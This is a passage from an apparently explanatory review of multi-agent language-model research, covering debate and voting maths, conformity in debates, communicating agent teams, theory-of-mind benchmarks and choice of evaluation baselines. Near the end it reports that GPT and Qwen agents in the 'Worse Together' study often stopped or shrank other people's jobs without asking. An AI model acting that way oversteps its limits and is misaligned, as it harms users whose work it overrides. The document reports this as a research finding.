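Suppose that all agents start with the same weights and everyone sees every answer. Each answer is then right with probability p, so the expected value of c is np. Since a = pA, the expected value of p′ is

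(pA + np) / (A + n) = p.

Debate can move an agent towards the right answer or away from it, but the two effects cancel out on average. This makes the agent's chance of answering correctly a martingale, which is a quantity whose expected value after the next step equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

For example, five agents might answer a question with two options, each starting with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Each agent is right with probability 3/5 = 0.6. On average, three of the five answers are right, and the updated belief stays at (3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6. If all five are right, every agent's belief rises to 0.8. If only one is right, it falls to 0.4.

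A majority vote on the first answers is right whenever at least three of the five agents are right. The probability of that is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68.

So voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68%, and the exchange of answers leaves each agent's expected accuracy at 60%.

Debates usually end with a vote too, so it is fairer to compare a vote before the exchange with a vote after it. In this example, the later vote is right about 67% of the time, slightly less often than the earlier one. The individual agents are no less accurate than before, but they have all updated on the same five answers, so they are more likely to be wrong at the same time. This makes the vote less reliable, because voting works best when errors are independent.

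Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, give a formula for how much this can matter when a group averages its members' estimates. If N estimates are equally reliable and each pair has correlation ρ, they are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7.

Voting also has the weakness that it amplifies whatever answer the model already tends to give, even a wrong one. Choi and colleagues' guarantee that a large enough vote will almost certainly be right assumes that the right answer is each agent's most likely one. If the weights in the example were 2 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, a vote of five would be right only 32% of the time, and adding agents would lower that percentage.

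### Where the argument can fail

The proof treats each answer as a vote, so an agent gives a flawless solution the same weight as one with an obvious mistake in the second line. But in the treasure-chest debate, the agents exchanged working that anyone could check, and the correct working should have counted for more. The theorem therefore shows what happens if agents learn from each other only how many gave each answer. Experiments are needed to test whether language models can learn more than that from an argument.

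The proof also assumes that the agents each agent listens to are, on average, exactly as well informed as it is. This holds for identical agents that all see one another. It can fail if the agents are different models, or if each one sees only its neighbours in a ring.

Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the five agents' average accuracy over five rounds. On several benchmarks it barely changed. Qwen's average on a medical exam stayed at about 80%, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The series also appears to begin after the first exchange of answers, so it may miss the biggest change. A single Qwen agent working alone averaged 81.4% on arithmetic, while the debating agents averaged 54.0% at the first recorded point. The theory predicts neither decline. Something was making the agents worse, perhaps bad arguments or trouble with the longer prompts.

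Several groups have since tried to tilt the process towards the truth.

Choi and colleagues tested a version of debate in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it for the remaining rounds. With five rounds of debate, Qwen's score on formal logic rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method can't be used in practice because it requires the correct answer in advance, but it shows how much the group loses when agents give up correct answers. In a practical version, agents keep an answer if it matches the previous round's majority. That raised the two-round average from about 73% to 76%, almost as good as the plain vote.

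If agents were more confident when right than when wrong, they could give more weight to the more confident answers. In the example with weights of 3 and 2, counting each right answer double raises the expected belief after one round from 0.60 to 0.68, while counting each wrong answer double instead lowers it to 0.51. The weighting therefore helps only if the confidence is accurate, and language models often state high confidence in wrong answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report a confidence from 0 to 10 that matches how often they are right, and to use the confidence that other agents report. They report better results than both ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks. The training rewards correct answers, so these agents bring in information from outside the conversation, which the agents in the martingale proof do not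 have.

**Starting with different answers.** Zhu and colleagues also generate more answers than they need and start the debate with a varied selection. This makes it more likely that one of the models proposes the right answer, but it does not by itself help the group recognise that answer.

Different models may make different mistakes, so a debate may benefit from mixing them. Zhang and colleagues let each agent draw at random from a set of models and found that all the debate methods they tried improved. The right control is a vote among the same mixture, since voting also benefits from variety. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) used three models from different companies on six benchmarks. A majority vote was right in 74.3% of cases, and in another 10% only a minority had the right answer. A perfect method for spotting those cases would score 84.3%, so a debate among these models has considerable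 room to beat the vote if the agents can tell a good minority argument from a bad one.

Nguyen and colleagues filter the debaters' messages by adding another agent. It reads all the answers and passes on, word for word, the ones that disagree most with each other and with the majority. The debaters also receive the last majority answer and a measure of how uncertain each message's author was. The following averages cover six benchmarks.

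| Model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

Filtered debate scored highest with all four models, beating the vote by one to six points. The filter needs extra model calls in every round, and a vote could use those calls to generate more answers. Ordinary debate beat the vote with two models and lost to it with the other two. Choi and colleagues reported a more one-sided result, even though the two studies share most of their benchmarks.

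### Agents talked out of correct answers

Debate can correct an agent's wrong answers, but it can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on its own. If discussion corrects 30% of its wrong answers, its accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. If discussion also changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, it loses 8 points and ends up at 78%. Agents that are more accurate at the start have more right answers to lose. An evaluator should therefore count both kinds of change, because a transcript can contain many corrections even when the debate lowered the score.

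In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent had given it, and less likely with each additional agent that agreed with them. This is a problem for debate, because a group needs to listen to a lone correct agent if it is to do better than a vote. The size of the effect varied a lot between models and tasks. On grade-school maths, the strongest and weakest models in the study both kept their correct answers far better than the one in between, so general ability does not predict very well whether a model will keep a correct answer.

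*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found severe conformity among small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters debating without guidance. Depending on the task and model, agents adopted the most common answer among their peers up to 85.5% of the time. Agreement within teams reached 90.1%, while accuracy fell below that of the simpler baselines. In up to 32.3% of cases, an agent had produced the right answer but the group discarded it. These models did better when each agent corrected its own work in isolation than when they debated.

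A model asked the same question twice may change its answer even when no other agent is involved, so not every change during a debate is conformity. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares agents that reconsider alone, agents that also see their peers' answers, and agents that see both the answers and the reasoning behind them. If agents change their answers as often alone as they do after seeing their peers' answers, peer pressure is not the cause. If seeing the reasoning has no further effect, the agents are probably responding only to how many peers chose each answer, as in the martingale model. These controls are easy to add, and any study of persuasion between agents should include them.

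An agent that gives in may not have been fully persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models as they answered questions that need an intermediate fact, called the bridge. For example, to name the capital of the country where a writer was born, a model must first identify the country. After agents switched to the majority's answer, their internal activity still contained the bridge behind their original answer. Artificially strengthening that signal brought the original answer back in two Qwen models, but not in a Gemma model. So when a debate ends in agreement, counting the agents that give an answer can overestimate how far the group has converged on it.

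The same work found that conformity depends heavily on the layout of the prompt. Hiding or removing an agent's own earlier answer raised a small Qwen model's conformity rate from 8% to 89%. An evaluator who changes what agents can see of their own earlier answers may therefore unintentionally make a stubborn group compliant.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites work by Kumarappan and Mujoo in which a single correct dissenter sharply reduced how often agents yielded to a wrong majority. The paper also sets a good standard for measuring conformity by comparing the debate with an independent vote that uses the same amount of computing. This separates mistakes the discussion caused from mistakes all the agents would have made anyway.

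These studies mostly test whether agents hold on to what they already know. A related failure, where the group never brings out facts that only one member has, needs a different kind of test. Zhang, Choi, Nguyen and their colleagues compared debate and voting directly, but they used models released in 2024 or earlier, most of them small. We therefore can't tell from their results how a debate among the strongest models of late 2026 would compare with a vote.

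### When communicating agents beat independent ones

More recent models have done much better when they share work in progress instead of opinions about an answer. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026; not the Park who worked on Smallville) gave agents long tasks with a score they could check as they worked. The agents had no roles and no leader. They posted results, failures and evidence to a shared log. Each was instructed to try a distinct approach and to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

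A majority vote is not the right control here, because an automatic scorer can pick out the best attempt even if only one agent found it. Park and colleagues compared a team of k communicating agents, written team@k, with the best result from k agents working separately, written best@k. Those separate agents form a silent team: they work on the same problem but have no channel for messages. If s of n solo attempts at a game succeeded, the chance that at least one of k attempts drawn from them succeeds is

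best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In one game, about 6 of 64 solo attempts succeeded, which gives best@3 = 26%. Teams of three solved it 90% of the time.

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar puzzle game by playing it. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 25 public games. They chose this model because newer ones already do so well on the benchmark that a team would have little left to improve.

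| Team size | Games solved by the team | Best of as many independent agents | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

A team of three thus matched the success of about four times as many independent agents, and a team of five matched more than six times as many. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but independent agents needed about four to five times as many tokens as the teams to match their success, so writing more does not fully explain the teams' advantage.

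The success rates are low and come from few games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games in any attempt, and one of those four accounts for about a third of the teams' total. Teams solved that game 65% of the time, while no solo agent solved it in 64 attempts. The exact multiples could be quite different with another set of games. The comparison of how far agents got covers all 25 games, and teams of five got further than the best of five independent agents in 18 of them and less far in 7.

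Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A would need one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B would need four and two. Working separately, each takes six hours. If A hands its result to B after the first stage, B finishes the second two hours later, and the team takes three hours in total. In general, independent agents take as long as the fastest single run through all the stages, while a team takes the sum of the fastest times for each stage. They assume that agents can tell real progress from false progress and can pass it on without extra time or effort.

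Something similar happened when teams wrote programs to pack irregular shapes into a rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the message, rewrote the program from scratch and made it fast enough to use. A third extended it to count contact with the rectangle's sides too. The team's final score was 0.945, ahead of 0.883 for the best of 60 solo runs and 0.894 for the best previously published result.

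The advantage disappeared when the budget was small. Independent agents led until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens, because teams spend effort on coordination before they gain from it. Park and colleagues also divided one agent's allowance of moves among five teammates in two of the games, and the team did worse than a single agent with the full allowance.

The second was the lack of a reliable score during the work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical computing tasks, the official check runs only after the agents have finished. Teams of two averaged 60.7%, compared with 52.5% for one agent and 62.4% for the better of two independent agents. This was a small experiment, and the difference between the last two figures may be noise, but the result fits the explanation. With no way to confirm progress partway through, the task effectively has one stage, and the model predicts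 no benefit from sharing. Two independent agents also produce two results to choose from, while a team working on shared files produces one. Park and colleagues suggest that debates fail for the same reason: the agents have no way to tell which answer is better, so they may give up a strong one for a weak one.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested how large such a team should be. They used Qwen3.8-27B on 12 tasks, including formal proofs and speeding up graphics-chip code, and gave each agent 12 hours. A team of ten with a shared forum beat the best of ten independent agents on eight of the tasks. On the four tasks tested with larger teams, scores fell as the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, and ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 every time. Members of a team copy each other's best solutions, which spreads good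 ideas quickly in a small group but leaves a large one exploring a single approach. Separate teams keep some of the independence that makes voting work.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports, so the workers never communicated directly. On the three tasks they report, these teams did worse than both the leaderless teams and the independent agents. Workers had to wait for the manager, and a discovery could reach other workers only if the manager passed it on.

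## Getting agents to take each other's point of view

Agents in a debate can read one another's answers, but agents that divide up a job usually hold different facts, so each has to work out what its partner knows and wants, and what the partner will do as a result. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Developers try to bring it out with prompts, and researchers test for it with questions, games and team tasks. A model can do very well on one kind of test and badly on another.

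### What counts as a right answer

A false-belief question tests whether a model can separate what it knows from what somebody else knows. In the classic version, one person leaves, another moves an object, and the model has to say where the absent person thinks the object is. Stories like this have been in print since the 1980s, so a model may have seen them in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions this leakage as a familiar criticism of the tests.

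*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo et al., 2026) gives an example in which agents A, B and C need to meet at 14:00, 15:00 or 16:00. All three confirm in a group chat that they are free at every one of those times. B then becomes unavailable at 14:00 and tells only A. C becomes unavailable at 15:00 and also tells only A. Each agent must choose the earliest time that, as far as it knows, works for everyone.

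| Agent | 14:00 | 15:00 | 16:00 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A believes | B is busy | C is busy | all free | 16:00 |
| B believes | B is busy | all free | all free | 15:00 |
| C believes | all free | C is busy | all free | 14:00 |

Only 16:00 actually works. A model that answers 16:00 for all three agents has solved the scheduling problem but is wrong about what B and C would pick, because neither has heard the other's news. A real team would not want B to propose 15:00, but getting B's and C's beliefs right is useful because it shows A that they will pick hours that fail unless A shares what it knows.

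### Prompting methods

A persona is a character description that the developer puts in an agent's prompt. One persona in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) is a systematic Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. Personas make agents differ from one another, but they contain no information about what a partner knows. Checking whether an agent behaves as the person described would is a separate task that requires human data.

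*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-stage method called SimToM. The model first cuts the story down to what one character knows, then answers the question from the shortened version. For agent C, the first stage should keep the group chat and C's own change of plan, and remove B's message to A. Nothing in the remaining text rules out 14:00, so the right answer becomes obvious. If the first stage leaves B's message in, the second will probably give the wrong answer.

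Another method, SymbolicToM, keeps an explicit record of who believes what, like the table above. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compared it with SimToM and other prompts on three small open models. On OpenToM, a set of stories with several characters, SymbolicToM worked best for Llama-3.1-8B, raising its accuracy from 42.5% to 48.8%. SimToM worked best for Qwen-2.5-7B, raising its accuracy from 40.5% to 45.6%. No prompt raised GPT-oss-20B's accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Showing the models sample questions with answers about related stories had larger effects, raising Qwen to 60.4% but lowering GPT-oss from 35.6% to 28.9%.

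An agent can also predict its partner's move before choosing its own. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play many rounds of a game like the room-booking problem. People often settle on taking turns in such games. GPT-4 took turns only when it had to predict the other player's move first, in which case it alternated from the sixth round onward.

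An agent that predicts its partner's actions must decide how many steps ahead to reason. Suppose the design and sales agents both want the room at ten. An agent that ignores its partner (depth 0) asks for ten. An agent that expects a depth-0 partner (depth 1) gives way and asks for eleven. An agent that expects a depth-1 partner (depth 2) asks for ten. Agents at depths 0 and 1 ask for different times, as do agents at depths 1 and 2. But two depth-1 agents clash at eleven and two depth-2 agents clash at ten, so deeper reasoning is not always better. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a hypothetical partner at each of the three depths, compares them with what the real partner does, and relies on the one that has matched best so far.

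### Knowing a belief and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories to test whether models apply what they know about other people's beliefs. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable once it is told that she paid. Mary can't see into the can, so the right answers are that she doesn't know, will pay, and acts reasonably. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. A later version of the paper also tested GPT-5.

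| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15% on a two-way choice is far worse than guessing. It suggests that GPT-4o was judging the characters by facts that only the reader had.

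Telling models to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped. GPT-4o's behaviour score went from 49.5% to 47.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 68.9%. Including the model's own answer to the awareness question in the prompt helped far more, raising behaviour scores to 82.8% for GPT-4o and 96.9% for Claude. Claude's judgement score also rose to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2%. Developers may therefore get better results by having an agent write down what its partner knows, and including that text in the prompt when it chooses an action, than by telling it to consider its partner's mental state.

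The size of the gap between awareness and behaviour also depends on the testing method. Gu and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B at 88.1% on awareness and 38.5% on behaviour, while Saxena and colleagues got 99.4% and 28.9% from the same model on the same benchmark. Saxena and colleagues scored the answer options by the probability the model assigned to each one, which may explain the difference.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they test only prediction. They call this literal theory of mind, and contrast it with functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to a partner. With people, testers can usually assume that someone who predicts a move will also use the prediction. To see whether language models do, Riemer and colleagues had them play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a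 partner that always made the same move. They measured regret, the points a player loses by not playing the best reply:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is the player's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the reward for the best possible play. A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so someone who plays at random against "always Rock" has an average regret of 1 per round.

Llama 2 70B predicted its partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time but had a regret of 0.97, hardly better than random play. Mixtral 8x7B predicted 96.7% of moves correctly and had a regret of 0.54. If Mixtral had played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

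Riemer and colleagues also tried Akata's method of predicting first. Compared with simply asking for a move, it cut Llama 3 70B's regret from 0.44 to 0.26 in Rock, Paper, Scissors, but it gave no clear improvement in the turn-taking game where it had helped GPT-4. Even when the researchers told the model what its partner was about to play, its regret was 0.24, while a simple program that learned from past rounds had a regret of 0.08.

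A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem. Its regret against fixed partners was only 0.07, although it predicted just 64% of their moves when asked. An evaluator therefore can't infer how well a model adapts from how well it predicts. The model was also much less reliable against partners that responded to its moves, with a regret of 0.91 in Rock, Paper, Scissors.

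### Results with newer models

Yin and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-6.1 Sol and three small Qwen3.5 models on a larger version of the meeting problem. Five agents have to schedule five meetings across sixteen time slots, and moving an existing commitment carries a penalty. Two of the agents learn that a commitment can no longer be moved, and the news goes either to everyone or to one go-between. The model reads the whole story, then has to reconstruct what each agent believes or, as a separate question, write the workable plan with the lowest penalty given what a particular agent knows.

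In the 91 stories that allow a direct comparison, Claude got all 455 sets of beliefs right but only 309 of the 455 plans (68%). Qwen3.5-9B got only 66 sets of beliefs right but 227 plans, so a model can plan correctly for someone even when it is partly wrong about their calendar. Gemini got every plan right on a slightly larger set of planning questions.

Giving Claude the correct beliefs in ordinary text raised its planning score from 69% to 77%, and giving them in symbolic form raised it to 84%. The remaining errors can't come from missing information about beliefs. Many were workable but inefficient plans.

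However, the planning scores are weak evidence of perspective-taking. In 466 of 485 cases, the best plan for the real world was also one of the best from the agent's own point of view, so a model could answer correctly without considering the agent's beliefs. In the 19 cases where the two differed, Gemini got all 19 right, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each, and the two smallest Qwen models got none.

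Belief scores can mislead in a similar way. When only the go-between heard the news, copying the real calendars would get 98.5% of entries right, because most entries never change, but it would get every entry right for only 20% of agents. An evaluator should count the agents whose entries are all right, or score only the entries where an agent's belief differs from reality.

Yin and colleagues also used household tasks, in which a model can assign jobs, send messages and explore. The three large models completed between 92.5% and 95% of the tasks. When Qwen3.5-4B was given a correct account of what each agent believed, it could always say where an agent thought an object was, but it completed only 20% of the tasks with the same help.

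*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bleaker result. Its agents work in a simulated house where each can enter only some rooms, send only a few messages and see only part of the relevant information. On the hard half of the benchmark, none of the seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed any single task three times out of three. The same models correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew. In one failed task, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one.

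The researchers generated the hard tasks by giving a task-writing agent examples that leading models had mostly failed, so the score of zero does not measure performance on ordinary household work. On the standard half of the tasks, the gap between knowing and acting disappeared for some models. Gemini-Pro, for example, completed 39% of those tasks per attempt but answered only 28% of the belief questions.

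### Guessing numbers that add up to a hidden target

In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl's 2026 summary uses a target of 55 to show why this is hard. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50. If they all then go up to 6, the total is 60. If they keep making the same correction as each other, they will go back and forth indefinitely. The group can succeed if five agents stay at 5 and five move to 6.

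Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and told agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona condition added a character description. The third condition kept the personas and also told agents to think about what others might guess.

To compare how the groups behaved, Riedl used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two agents' current guesses X₁ and X₂ and something to predict, T, it splits into four parts:

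I(X₁, X₂; T) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundancy + synergy.

Redundancy is information that either agent's guess provides on its own. If two agents' guesses always rise and fall together, someone who has seen one guess learns nothing from the other. Synergy is information that only the two guesses together provide. If T depends on whether one agent guesses high while the other guesses low, either guess alone is useless for predicting T, but the two together are enough.

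Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess. With a target of 55, a guess of 6 becomes +0.5 and a guess of 5 becomes −0.5. For the main analysis, Riedl then sorted these values into high and low, took T to be the same two agents' next guesses, and compared the result with shuffled data to see how much synergy would appear by chance. High synergy doesn't necessarily mean good teamwork, since two agents can be linked in a complicated way that doesn't bring the total closer to the target.

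The "think about others" prompt made groups more predictable. Knowing three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error, unlike in the other two conditions. But the third agent's guess added almost nothing to the best pair's, which suggests redundancy. More of these groups also had agents that settled into different habits, such as guessing consistently high or low.

The evidence that the agents' behaviour became more complementary is mixed. In the main test, 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of "think about others" groups had significant synergy. A stricter version, which removed the behaviour expected from agents searching independently, found synergy only in the "think about others" condition, but that condition showed none with a different correction for trends over time.

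However, the success rates of GPT-4.1 groups did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Riedl also ran about 100 groups per condition with other models.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and "think about others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

With this many groups, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. Personas alone appear to have helped Gemini and Qwen, with no sign that thinking about others helped further. Qwen agents sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning about what the others might be doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

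The third prompt also told agents to adjust their guesses "to complement the group", so any effect could come from this advice to be different rather than from reasoning about other agents' views. A fourth condition that gave the advice without asking agents to think about others would help separate the two explanations.

### One model writing both sides

A developer can have one model write a conversation between two characters instead of using separate agents. That model has access to both characters' secrets and goals, so neither character has to find anything out. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference this makes by running social scenarios with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B in three setups: one model wrote everything, two agents each had only their own information, or two agents also had each other's secrets and goals. GPT-4 scored how well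 the characters achieved their goals.

Overall, characters did significantly better when one model wrote both sides. The third arrangement, in which separate agents could see each other's information, helps explain why. In a task where two strangers have to find a mutual friend, these agents did about as well as the single writer, so access to information accounted for most of the advantage. When one model wrote the conversation, the characters seemed to guess the friend's name almost at once. It came up 13% of the way through on average, compared with 39% for separate agents that couldn't see each other's information.

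In a bargaining task, agents that could see the other side's information still did not match the single writer, which also controlled whether both characters said yes. The single writer's conversations ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents. A high rate of deals isn't always good, because a buyer should walk away from a price that is too high. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on conversations written by a single model, which apparently taught it to agree. Separate agents then reached deals 93% of the time but barely improved at finding mutual friends.

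The exact figures are weak evidence about current systems because the models are old and a model judge supplied the goal scores. The shortcut can be hard to spot. Zhou and colleagues could not tell from the Smallville paper that one model wrote the agents' conversations, but they found this in the first public code.

EnactToM includes a more recent comparison of shared and private information. Juneja and colleagues ran every candidate task with all secrets revealed to all agents and kept only those that the agents could then complete. This is similar to Zhou's third arrangement, because the agents remain separate. The check rules out tasks that are too hard physically, which made up 51% of the candidates when the researchers left it out. But it can't give a fair estimate of how much private information lowers success, since the benchmark includes only tasks that agents passed with full information.

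### Varying the partner

A test of perspective-taking needs partners that call for different actions. To check this before testing any model, Riemer and colleagues suggest calculating the average regret from using the best reply to one partner against a partner drawn at random. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the best reply to "always Rock" is Paper. Its regret is 0 against Rock, 1 against Paper and 2 against Scissors, for an average of 1 per round. If the average is 0, the same behaviour suits every partner, so a high score is not evidence of adaptation.

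An evaluator can apply the same idea to what partners know. In one version of the meeting problem, B announces its change of plan to everyone, and in the other, B tells only A. The real calendars are identical, but in the second version A has to pass the news to C before C can choose a time that works. If messages are penalized, A should send one only when C needs it. The evaluator can run both versions with a perspective prompt, with no added prompt, and with a control prompt of similar length that asks only for careful thought. It would be good evidence of perspective-taking if the perspective prompt led to more successful meetings than the control, mainly in the version where C lacks the news. An equal gain in both versions would suggest that the extra instructions help in general.

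Partners' aims can vary in the same way. A booking agent might face one partner that needs ten o'clock and another that needs eleven, while its own instructions stay the same. An agent that takes the partner's aims into account should ask for a different hour for each, and both meetings should end up on the calendar.

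## Choosing the standard of success and a fair comparison

An evaluator can check a calendar to see whether two agents booked the same room, but most joint tasks allow several standards of success, and each measures something different about the team. The evaluator also needs a comparison, because a team's score of 30% may be good or bad depending on what a single agent could score on the same work.

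### Which ground truth to use

| Standard | What it can show | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Whether the group's answer is right | Fresh questions that models have not seen in training | One member may have found the answer alone |
| Automatic tests | Whether the finished product works | Tests that cover the whole task | Work can pass and still fail in ways the tests don't cover |
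| Computed optimum | How far the team fell short of the best possible result | A task simple enough to solve exactly | The optimum depends on values the designer chose |
| Game payoffs | What each agent gained or lost | Little, once the rules exist | The game may have little in common with real work |
| Human data | Whether simulated people behave like real ones | Recruiting people or finding records | People often cooperate badly, so a close match is not a sign of competence |

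Automatic tests are enough if the evaluator only needs to know whether a team finished the job. A pass rate doesn't show how much better the team could have done, so measuring that requires comparing the team's result with an optimum or a strong baseline.

Evaluators tend to use a model judge for work that has no standard of this kind, such as a report or a design. The TeamBench benchmark (Kim et al., 2026) divides tasks among a planner, an executor and a verifier. According to its website, model verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic grader. An evaluator relying only on the verifiers would have counted about half of the failures as successes.

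### A budget that is too small for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different person but draw on the same resource. It used 77 scenarios in four environments. Three of the environments, with 74 of the scenarios, make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Qwen3.8-max, though not every environment included all five.

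In one scenario, four researchers have 92 computing jobs to run overnight. The jobs would use 288 million tokens, but the shared budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 tests are evidence for a launch decision on Monday, Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper, Omar's 40 checks are routine, and Rosa's two-stage build can wait until Friday. All the jobs start automatically and take 900 minutes. If nobody intervenes, the jobs use up the budget after about 310 minutes with hardly anything finished, so someone has to stop the less important ones early.

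Paliskara and colleagues gave every job a value in line with its user's priority, and a program checked all the combinations that fit the budget to find the most valuable one. Some jobs have diminishing returns. For example, any three of Viktor's ten experiments provide 63% of the value of all ten and use 30% of the tokens.

The agents never see these values and have to infer priorities from what their users say about deadlines and consequences. Because the researchers made up the numbers, Paliskara and colleagues tested whether the result depended on them by rescoring the runs with 1,000 random sets of values per scenario that kept the same order of priority. The number of scenarios in which a single agent beat the team changed by at most two for any model.

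### Four formations

They compared four arrangements, which they call formations:

- **Solo:** one agent does all the work for one person, who owns every job.
- **Coordinator:** one agent receives everyone's requests and acts for all of them.
- **Silent team:** each person has a separate agent, and the agents can't send messages.
- **Peer-to-peer team:** each person has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another.

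A gap between the solo and coordinator results would suggest trouble weighing several people's wishes, since the tasks are the same. Comparing the coordinator with a silent team shows how much performance drops when the work is split, and letting the team exchange messages shows how much of that loss communication recovers. The table gives the share of the optimum that each formation reached in the budget scenarios.

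| Model | Coordinator | Silent team | Peer-to-peer team | Lost by splitting | Recovered by talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 64% | 7% | 30% | 57 points | 23 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 32% | 2% | 12% | 30 points | 10 points |

For Opus 5, talking made up 40% of the loss and left the team 34 points behind the coordinator. The coordinator had no other agent to coordinate with, but it still fell 36 points short of the optimum. Someone who compared the team only with the optimum would see a 70-point gap and might blame all of it on poor cooperation.

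Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. The GPT and Qwen agents also often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, which Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so users can't tell from the total value whether agents interfered with their jobs, which they would care about.

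The comparison with a single agent also applies to other kinds of work. *CooperBench* (2026), for instance, compares cooperating coding agents with one agent given the same total workload.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare because some tasks are easier than others. A normalised score places the team between a floor and a ceiling:

normalised score = (team − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

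The floor should be a result that takes no cooperation, such as random guessing, a simple fixed rule or a silent team. The ceiling can be a computed optimum or the score of one agent with all the information. A team gets 0 if it matches the floor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. With the silent team as floor and the coordinator as ceiling, the Opus 5 team gets (30 − 7) / (64 − 7) = 0.40. With the optimum as ceiling, it gets (30 − 7) / (100 − 7) = 0.25. The lower figure also reflects mistakes that a single agent makes even with all the information.

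The choice of floor can even change the sign of the score. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, questions with four options. The facts given to every agent favoured a wrong option, while the facts split among them favoured the right one. The agents chose the right answer 18.2% of the time after debate and 7.7% of the time when they voted without discussion. A single agent with all the facts chose it 92.5% of the time. With the vote as the floor, debate scores (18.2 − 7.7) / (92.5 − 7.7) = 0.12, a modest success. With random guessing (25%) as the floor, it scores −0.10.

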